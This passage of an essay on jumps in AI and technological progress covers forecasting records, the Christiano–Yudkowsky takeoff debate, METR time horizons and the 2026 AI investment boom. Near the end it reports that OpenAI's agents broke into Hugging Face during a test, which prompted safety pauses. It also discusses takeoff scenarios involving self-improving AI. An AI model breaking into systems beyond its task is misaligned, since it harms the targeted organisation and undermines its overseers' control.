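| 2 | 24% | 30% | 24% |
| 3 | 22% | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 20% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The old method's error falls by 2 points a year and the new method's error halves every year, so neither jumps. But the record falls by 2 points and then by 9, when the new method overtakes the old one. This puts the third year's result three and a half years ahead of the trend. Anyone who had tested the new method in the first two years could have predicted that result by halving its second-year error of 30 points.

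The gap appears because the contests are a year apart. If each method improves at a steady rate between contests, they draw level at about 23 per cent roughly four months after the second contest. Monthly tests would show the record falling much faster from then on, but without a sudden drop.

Image recognition may well have followed this pattern, but nobody entered a deep network in the contests of 2010 and 2011, so there are no contest results to confirm it. Translation researchers did test neural networks close to the crossover. In 2014 the networks beat a statistical system by only 1.5 BLEU points, and the larger gains came over the next two years.

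Overtaking also explains why jumps and faster progress tend to occur together. A method that overtakes its rival must have been improving faster, and it normally continues to do so for a while. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

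### Steady gains cross a threshold of use

The jump is larger if something keeps the new method from competing until it is far ahead. Early aeroplanes were held back in this way by their lack of range, and missiles are an even clearer example. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start fast to land far away. Grace calculates that it needs about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic by the shortest route. A Lockheed Constellation had crossed at 288 knots in 1945. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a huge margin, however gradually rockets had improved. Someone who followed both trends could have predicted this.

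An AI program often has to reach a certain accuracy before it is worth using at all. Suppose a clerk needs 10 minutes to configure an order by hand, 4 minutes to check a program's version, and another 12 to correct that version if it is wrong. If the program gets 40 per cent of orders right, using it takes 11.2 minutes on average, which is slower than working by hand. At 60 per cent, it takes 8.8 minutes. A sensible office would therefore go from giving the program no orders to giving it all of them, even though the average time fell by only about a fifth.

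R1 probably crossed such a threshold at Digital. Machine translation fell just short of one in 1966. The Air Force's edited machine output would have been cheaper than a contractor's translation if it had cost a tenth less. A program can also fall back below its threshold. If a company changes its products and nobody updates the rules, the program gives more wrong answers and stops saving time.

### Unused data and hardware

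AlexNet combined old training methods with graphics processors and a collection of photographs, both of which had been available for years. When a field leaves such resources unused, the possible gains accumulate. If suitable hardware doubles in speed every two years and researchers keep their old machines for six years, the first team to switch gets an eightfold increase in speed at once.

The backlog can't be the whole explanation, though. Once it was used up, progress should have slowed to the rate at which hardware improves, but the winning entry's error rate in the image contest fell by a larger proportion in 2014 and 2015 than in 2012. More teams and more money helped, and neural networks may have been improving faster than their rivals all along. Reasoning models also drew on an unused resource, because developers had previously let models do little computation before answering.

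*Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests a more gradual version of this. Researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but be unable to explore most of them until they have faster computers. Steady progress in hardware should then produce a steady supply of successful ideas, and a jump would need another cause, such as a field being slow to adopt the new machines. The post predicts that algorithms for parallel hardware will keep improving as fast as before, because progress in parallel hardware has not slowed as it has for ordinary processors. Neural networks fit this prediction well.

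### Gains that grow with scale

Some methods have an advantage that is hard to see in a small test. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives the example of replacing an algorithm that takes n steps to process n items with one that takes log₂ n. With 4 items, the new algorithm takes 2 steps instead of 4, so it is twice as fast. With 16 items it is four times as fast, and with a million items about 50,000 times as fast.

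Sherry and Thompson found that better algorithms had outpaced better hardware in 18 per cent of the algorithm families they studied when the problems had a thousand items, and in 43 per cent when they had a billion.

Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments that the transformer had this kind of advantage over recurrent networks. A growing advantage does not by itself cause a jump, because the benefit grows gradually if developers enlarge their models gradually. The benefit looks sudden if developers move from small models to very large ones in a few years, as they did between 2017 and 2020, or if someone runs the first large test after a long series of small ones.

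### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts used the years-of-progress measure to look for jumps in its 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. In 20 of the trends, at least one result was ten or more years ahead of the trend. Many of the trends were too noisy for this to mean much, but ten events were clearly more than a century ahead. They include nuclear weapons, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first intercontinental missile and an Egyptian pyramid from about 2650 BC. Jumps like these contributed 14 per cent of all progress in the average trend, and 38 per cent in trends that had at least one.

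These figures are a loose upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. One possible reason is that a customer with enough money can order a bigger ship but can't order a sudden improvement in how well ships do their job.

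AI Impacts examined two AI trends in the study, the image contest and the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and found no ten-year jump in either. The chess ratings rose so smoothly that Grace found a 2008 result eye-catching for being four years ahead of the trend.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps, and judged each one mostly by reading its Wikipedia entry. He decided that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24 per cent of the technologies.

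These are one person's quick judgements, and Sempere acknowledges that his interest in jumps may make him see too many. In the comments on his survey, an AI Impacts researcher offered a partial check based on the eight technologies that both projects covered. Sempere had listed seven of them as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. If the same proportion held for all 12 of Sempere's plausible big jumps, about 10 per cent of technologies would pass the stricter test. Sempere's own estimate is also about 10 per cent. The researcher suspected that broad categories such as robotics inflate the count, since they contain more technologies that might jump. But when Sempere compared broad and narrow categories, he found big jumps in 24 per cent of each.

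For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to 30 per cent, partly because GPT-3 might have been a jump, though he did not claim a principled way to make the adjustment. Commenters disagreed about GPT-3. It was ten times as large as the previous largest language model, released a few months earlier, but its predictions of text improved about as much as earlier models had suggested. One commenter argued that any jump was therefore in spending, and that spending could hardly produce a large jump in AI because the trend was already so steep. By this commenter's estimate, a secret project that spent $1 trillion while others spent about $100 million would have been slightly under four years ahead.

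This may be why no case in the table reaches ten years. It is much easier to be many years ahead of a trend that hardly moves. According to Grace, the height of the tallest structures took seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 metres, so a pyramid of 62.5 metres was thousands of years ahead of the trend.

### Jumps in algorithms

Sherry and Thompson collected 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. All the algorithms in a family solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved so much that once impossible problems became practical to solve.

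One such family arranges items in a search tree so that a computer can find them as quickly as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971, Knuth published a method that takes about n³ steps for n items, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced this to about n log n. For 100 items, Knuth's method takes roughly a million steps and Hu and Tucker's takes roughly 700. When Sherry and Thompson wrote, nobody had found an exact method with a better growth rate.

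"How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?" describes improvements in algorithms as "large, but infrequent", in contrast to the smooth progress of hardware. This result is partly due to the study's definition, which counts an improvement only if it lowers the rate at which the worst-case number of steps grows as the problem gets larger. The SAT solver Chaff would not count, because faster engineering leaves that rate unchanged. Clause learning would not count either, because it helps greatly with many industrial problems but gives no better guarantee for the worst ones. The study also excludes neural networks, because it covers only methods that guarantee a correct answer.

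By contrast, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that improvements in those six areas tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. This is compatible with Sherry and Thompson's finding if most practical progress comes from the smaller improvements that their definition leaves out.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on continuity

Ships and sorting algorithms may be poor guides to AI, so some researchers have argued from theory instead. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a published chat log about "takeoff", the transition to AI that is far more capable than people. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had argued for a continuous takeoff in a 2018 essay. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even in this slower scenario, the economy would grow by about 19 per cent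 a year for four years before annual growth reached 100 per cent.

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse but almost as useful. The slightly worse AI would be worth a great deal of money. If an AI that could take over the world cost a certain sum to build, then six months earlier it would have been worth spending half as much on one that could only transform the economy. He also thinks that past AI applications have depended relatively little on single key insights.

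This reasoning applies when a new method starts out worse than the old one and then overtakes it. If the new method might be worth billions, investors will pay people to test and improve it while it is still behind, so its success should surprise few investors. AlexNet could surprise people more easily because it came from a small academic group in a contest with little money at stake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, replied that a slightly worse technology often has a much smaller effect. The Wright brothers had earlier prototypes, but none that flew just a little more slowly. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that had most of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

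His clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, the number after g generations is k^g times the original. After 10,000 generations, the number falls to about 1/22,000 of the original if k is 0.999 but grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001, so a change of 0.2 per cent in k determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away.

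Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could behave in a similar way. Suppose each improvement makes possible a further one that is k times as large. If k is less than 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

times the first improvement. That is 2 for a k of 0.5, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99, but there is no limit once k reaches 1. Christiano had argued that mediocre self-improvement would come before the impressive kind, and the formula supports him to some extent, since the total becomes large well before k reaches 1. But it doesn't say how quickly k will rise. If it takes five years to go from 0.5 to 1, people will have plenty of warning. Yudkowsky suggested that the mediocre stage might come only a month before the impressive one, or even an hour.

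Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but can't build spacecraft, so a modest change in brain design seems to have made humans capable in many fields at once. Christiano argues that this happened because evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness. AI developers are, so he expects them to achieve it as early as they can. Yudkowsky answered that such a design is just as possible even if evolution was selecting for something else. He is right, but AI developers may reach it through a series of useful intermediate designs that evolution wouldn't have selected for.

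History can't easily settle the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because both expect every new method to have weaker predecessors. Yudkowsky pointed out that people can always find something continuous when they look back. A reader of *A prior for technological discontinuities* similarly asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the perspective of Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs. Christiano is also uncertain of his own view, and gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten.

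### Hanson's evidence on uneven innovation

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that most of the value of innovation has come from many small improvements and that AI has been no exception. He proposes citations as a test, because a larger advance usually attracts more of them. He points to a study that divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. In most fields, the results followed the same curve. If AI research were unusually "lumpy", meaning that more of its progress came in a few large pieces, its curve should look different. Hanson expected that it would not.

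AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* attributes a broader claim to him, that by this measure academic progress is not lumpy in any field. The shared curve doesn't establish that, because it could be very uneven everywhere, with a few papers collecting most of the citations. Hanson himself adds that citations may depend on a paper's rank in its field instead of the size of its advance, though he considers this unlikely. If the best paper of the year always gets 1,000 citations and the tenth best 100, the curve looks the same whether the best advance was twice as large as the tenth or a thousand times as large.

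Small innovations can also add up to a sudden result. A reader of Hanson's post observed that none of the many improvements behind the first atomic bomb produced any nuclear yield by itself, but together they produced 22 kilotons. Hanson's evidence concerns the size of individual innovations, while Yudkowsky worries about the effect of combining them.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson calls three things rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve many abilities at once, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. A reader replied that the first two are related, since an AI that could improve itself would bring both. If each had a 1 in 10 chance and they were independent, the chance of all three together would be 1 in 1,000, but if the first two always coincided, it would be 1 in 100.

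Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. The program learned the board game Go without human knowledge of the game and outplayed earlier programs. Hanson replied that one big earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, but that two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

Gundlach and colleagues' November 2025 reconstruction is a better challenge to Hanson than AlphaGo Zero. It covers a decade of language models instead of one striking program, and attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains to two changes, although it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Christiano's view has held up fairly well on broad measures. A straight line fitted to the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress. His view has held up less well in mathematics. In October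 2025 OpenAI's models were finding solutions already in print, and seven months later they disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős.

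## What the record implies for forecasting AI

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the general shape of AI progress. Others have predicted that machines would do a particular thing by a particular date, and many of those dates have passed. Most of the early predictions were too optimistic, but since 2021, forecasters asked about AI scores in mathematics and language have mostly underestimated them.

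### Predictions that came too early

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that he had prepared with Allen Newell. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), makes four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and one would write music that critics considered valuable. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

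IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years later than predicted. The theorem prediction is harder to date. The SAM prover contributed to new mathematics in 1966, but only with a person guiding it. EQP proved the Robbins conjecture without such guidance in 1996, also about thirty years late. Whether the music prediction has come true depends on the critic, and most psychological theories still aren't written as programs.

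According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, psychologists and mathematicians criticised the speech heavily. A dry *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* advised would-be prophets never to make negative predictions. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon still called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. His assessment is defensible if the only question is what machines can eventually do. But a research funder in 1958 also needed to know when, and the dates were badly wrong.

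*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34 per cent) put the date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39 per cent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which is evidence against the popular theory that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives.

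The cluster of predictions at 16 to 25 years is weak evidence of bias, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge. If people spread their predictions evenly over the next fifty years, 20 per cent would fall in any ten-year band. Experts also often disagreed by fifty years, which is more damaging because most of them must then be far from the truth. Armstrong and Sotala blame a lack of feedback. People become good at judging things when they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years won't find out for a long time.

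They also distinguish "grind", which takes work and money, from "insight", which takes an unexpected idea. People can estimate grind fairly well. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they took its age as a sign that nobody was about to prove it. Levent Alpöge announced his proof with Claude fourteen years later. This doesn't refute their point, since they had said any such estimate needs very wide margins.

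Companies also make predictions with deadlines, often while raising money. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese analysis of AI bubbles, collected 239 predictions and promises. Of the 124 with a reported outcome, 13 came true on time, 5 came true late, 17 came partly true and 89 haven't come true. The analysts judged the outcomes themselves, and the collection is weighted towards Elon Musk, who made 78 of the promises, and self-driving cars, the subject of 95. The collection is better evidence about what companies tell investors than about how well researchers forecast.

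### Forecasts that results overtook

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley began a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared their first predictions with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Best score by that date |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
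| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to cause mistakes) | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected it to pass 50 per cent in 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, but it did so in 2022. He had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record, to forecast the score for 2026, and they gave only about a one in four chance that it would be above 50.3 per cent.

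The result came out on the day the question closed. With a deadline one day earlier, the best score would have been about 7 per cent, and the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have looked slightly too optimistic. A single deadline is therefore a poor test of a forecaster when progress comes in jumps.

The record came from Minerva, a Google language model that had extra training on mathematical text and wrote out its working. A commenter on Steinhardt's article recalled that the only results available to the forecasters came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 without step-by-step prompting. Wei and colleagues did not publish that technique until January 2022. A low score on a new test may also only mean that few people have tried it. The same commenter pointed out that scores on another benchmark, LAMBADA, rose from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of its introduction.

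Forecasts made just after this jump were much more accurate. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the predictions he had registered in July 2022. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6 per cent, slightly below the middle of his predicted range, and the MMLU score was somewhat above the middle. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus were about as accurate. He had correctly expected larger models and better step-by-step reasoning to help, though he had forgotten that larger models would also have more training data. These were improvements to known methods, which are closer to steady effort than to new insight. However, this record covers only two questions, and the professional forecasters from the first contest missed badly on MMLU again.

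A larger test began in 2022, when 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on general forecasting questions) took part in a tournament about risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
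| The MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad result came in July 2025. All four outcomes depended on better language models, so they count as fewer than four independent mistakes. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, though. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines actually removed.

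### Extending a trend

In the same tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was more accurate than most individual forecasts, but it did not beat the formula either. Many questions concerned things that change slowly, so they were easy to forecast by extending the trend. When forecasting AI, the difficult part is deciding which trend to extend.

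METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, provides the best-known example. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and estimates the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this "time horizon" rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The doubling time depends on where the trend begins:

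| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 | Horizon two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 71 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 254 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 1,570 hours |

The first line leads to tasks of less than two working weeks by late 2027, and the last to tasks of about nine working months. So far the faster lines seem to fit better. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was above all three, with a time horizon of about 12 hours according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast of the time horizon looked clearly too low by early March. But Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later estimated doubling times of around four months, which is slower than the fastest line.

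METR may not be able to settle the matter with its present tasks. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The horizon is the task length at which a system fails half the time, so METR needs enough tasks that the system fails, and it has few that are long enough. Every projection in the table is above 16 hours. METR also made a correction in March that cut recent values by up to 20 per cent, but this matters much less than the 16-hour limit or the choice of starting year.

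Other forecasters use this series as an input, so its problems affect their forecasts too. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that originally used METR's horizons to predict when an AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The modellers have since improved their evidence by adding revenue data and measurements of how much AI speeds up work, but their predicted dates hardly changed.

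A long, regular trend can still be a bad guide to the future. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and generalized this into a law of acceleration. He later predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He had no good reason to think that coal, or whatever replaced it, would keep doubling.

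There are reasons to expect AI progress to slow down or to speed up, and a straight-line forecast accounts for neither possibility. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms have depended on growth in compute, which shortages of power or capital could slow. But AI now helps with AI research. They calculate that progress could speed up without extra people or computers if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect since the arrival of coding agents at 9 per cent, though they think it is increasing.

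### Asking experts

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey of AI specialists and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 they expected AI to have a greater impact than they had predicted the previous summer. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

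Those dates are 24 and 21 years away, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found so common. This may be a coincidence, because the survey set a demanding standard that requires AI to outdo all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute itself suspects, based on recent benchmark results, that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

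Answers also depend on how a question is worded. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader objected to how it reported the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress, because the panel had judged which scenario would best match reality, not whether any of them would come true exactly. The institute agreed to correct the description. The difference matters when reality falls between two scenarios, because one of them will still be the best match.

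Experts have the clear advantage of hearing about new results early, which helps with forecasts for the next year or two. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters at first gave only about a 5 per cent chance that the MATH score would exceed 55 per cent in 2024. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to foresee Minerva, and suggests that the AI specialists may have done better simply because they had heard about it in time.

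For longer forecasts, AI researchers' knowledge of today's systems may matter little. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society rest largely on assumptions about how technology has developed in the past, which few AI researchers have studied. If so, averaging more of their opinions won't remove an error most of them share.

### Counting past jumps

A third approach is to ask how often jumps have happened. If they occur at random at an average rate of r per year, the chance that ten years pass without one is e^(−10r), so the chance of at least one is

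1 − e^(−10r)

The answer depends mainly on what one chooses to count:

| What counts as a jump | Number | Years | Chance of at least one in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gain ten years or more ahead of trend (the matrix multiplication result) | 1 | 60 | 15% |
| Resolution, clause learning, image recognition, the transformer and reasoning models | 5 | 60 | 57% |
| All seven cases | 7 | 60 | 69% |
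| Image recognition, the transformer and reasoning models, counted from 2012 | 3 | 14 | 88% |

The second row leaves out expert systems and the generative AI of 2022, where adoption jumped more than ability did. Excluding the transformer too, since its first results were arguably too modest to count, would leave four jumps instead of five and lower the figure from 57 per cent to 49.

The estimate in the last row is too high because its period starts in the year of AlexNet, which guarantees at least one jump. Leaving AlexNet out gives two jumps in 14 years and a chance of 76 per cent. But starting in 1965 also has a drawback, because far fewer people worked on AI then and the true rate of jumps may have risen since.

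Even if everyone agreed on the list, five events are too few to fix the rate precisely. The usual 95 per cent range for a count of five is about 1.6 to 11.7, which puts the chance between 24 and 86 per cent. The formula also assumes that jumps are independent, but Yin and Wang found that advances cluster. The chance should therefore be higher soon after a jump and lower during a long plateau. The list may also leave out jumps that attracted little attention.

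The method is therefore useful for rejecting extreme views, such as that another jump is almost impossible, but not for much more. It gives no information about which task the next jump will affect or how large it will be.

### Spotting a method whose advantage grows

Scale-dependent improvements such as the transformer are hard to notice before they produce a jump, even for someone who follows the research closely, because small experiments give poor estimates of how their advantage grows with scale.

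Suppose a new method's advantage grows by 26 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute. A researcher measures the advantage at two scales, one with ten times the compute of the other, and each measurement may be off by up to 10 per cent in either direction. The measured growth could then be anything from 3 to 54 per cent. Over a further 100,000-fold increase in compute, the advantage would grow 3.2-fold, but the researcher could project anything from 1.2-fold, which would hardly justify switching methods, to 8.6-fold.

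If the two tests are a thousandfold apart, the same errors give a projection between 2.3-fold and 4.4-fold. That is a much better forecast, but the larger test costs a hundred times as much as before. A laboratory with dozens of candidate methods can't afford to run it on all of them, so it has to use weak evidence to choose which ones to test at scale. A method that nobody chooses can stay obscure for years.

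### Stalled methods and deliberate pauses

Forecasts of setbacks have to distinguish between a method that stops improving, a market that collapses, and developers who decide to slow down. A method has stalled if people keep adding effort or compute and the results barely improve. Cyc is the clearest example, because it kept growing but never learned by reading. The Epoch index shows no sign of a general stall in language models. But the index tracks the best models, so one method could stall unnoticed while another took over.

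Until 2026, none of the seven cases included a slowdown that leading developers chose for safety reasons. That August, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Axios. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

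Short pauses barely show up in the data. If METR's time horizon doubles every 89 days, a two-week delay lowers it by about 10 per cent, which is less than the largest corrections METR made in March. A six-month delay would leave it at about a quarter of its expected value. The six-month figure assumes that every leading company stops at once, but the 2026 pauses covered particular kinds of work at particular companies.

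Pauses also end differently from stalls. After a pause, developers still have their methods, staff and computers, so they may catch up quickly, and a forecaster could mistake the recovery for a jump. Past trends are little help in predicting when a pause will start, because that depends on accidents and on what governments and rival companies do.

### Today's boom and the 1980s

A market can collapse while its technology continues to work, as happened with expert systems. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) covers some 200 booms in which a new technology needed a lot of construction. Three in four ended in a bust, with a median fall in share prices of 58 per cent within three years of the peak. One of the busts was in British bicycles in the 1890s, and people kept riding bicycles afterwards. The record of busts is therefore a reason to worry about AI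 shares, but little evidence about whether AI will keep improving.

Revenue is the first clear difference from the 1980s. Judging by Haigh's remark about company sizes, the four leading expert-system software companies together took in at most $120 million a year at their height, or perhaps $360 million at today's prices. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was about $17 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). OpenAI's revenue is less certain. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a source who put its annualised revenue at $50 billion in October, while Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September.

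Spending has grown even more. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. About $70.7 billion is due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at the same rate. If sales stopped growing, the company could not pay for its plans out of income.

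Even Anthropic's current profitability is unclear. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* calls the company unprofitable. Both may be right, because adjusted figures usually leave out some costs.

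Warren and Gildea find that, across the industry, revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. This is reassuring, because earlier booms that ended badly had usually built ahead of paying customers. But to cover the data centres planned for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64 per cent a year, to 2.7 times today's level. If it grew by 40 per cent a year, it would cover about 73 per cent of the cost, and if it stayed flat, only about 37 per cent. The estimates are their own, and they write for investors, but the figures leave little room for revenue to grow more slowly than required.

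In the 1980s, much of the money for AI came from governments and from companies that wanted to try expert systems. Today more of it comes from large technology companies and lenders. Huxiu estimates that firms have issued more than $680 billion of AI-related bonds. Some investors also supply the AI companies they invest in. Nvidia, which sells chips, and Google were among the companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. If a supplier's investment comes back to it as orders, its sales partly reflect its own confidence rather than customer demand.

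Anthropic's shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price when they listed on 19 November 2026, but investors were already nervous. The Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11 per cent since early October, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes growing doubts about whether returns will justify the spending and debt.

The computer scientist Henry Kautz argued in 2022 that a third AI winter is unlikely, and investment figures give him some support. According to Huxiu, which uses Stanford's AI Index, private investment in AI fell by 28 per cent between 2021 and 2023 but more than tripled by 2025. By contrast, attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. Some areas of AI did lose much more of their funding after 2021, including business automation, where investment dropped by 86 per cent while money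 moved into language models.

That record is less comforting now that so much of the money has gone into one kind of AI. Investors who lose faith in language models may find no other area of AI large enough to take their money. A bust would also affect researchers sooner than it did in the 1980s. A knowledge engineer could keep writing rules on a cheap workstation after the Lisp companies failed, but the developers of today's largest models need funding for ever more compute.
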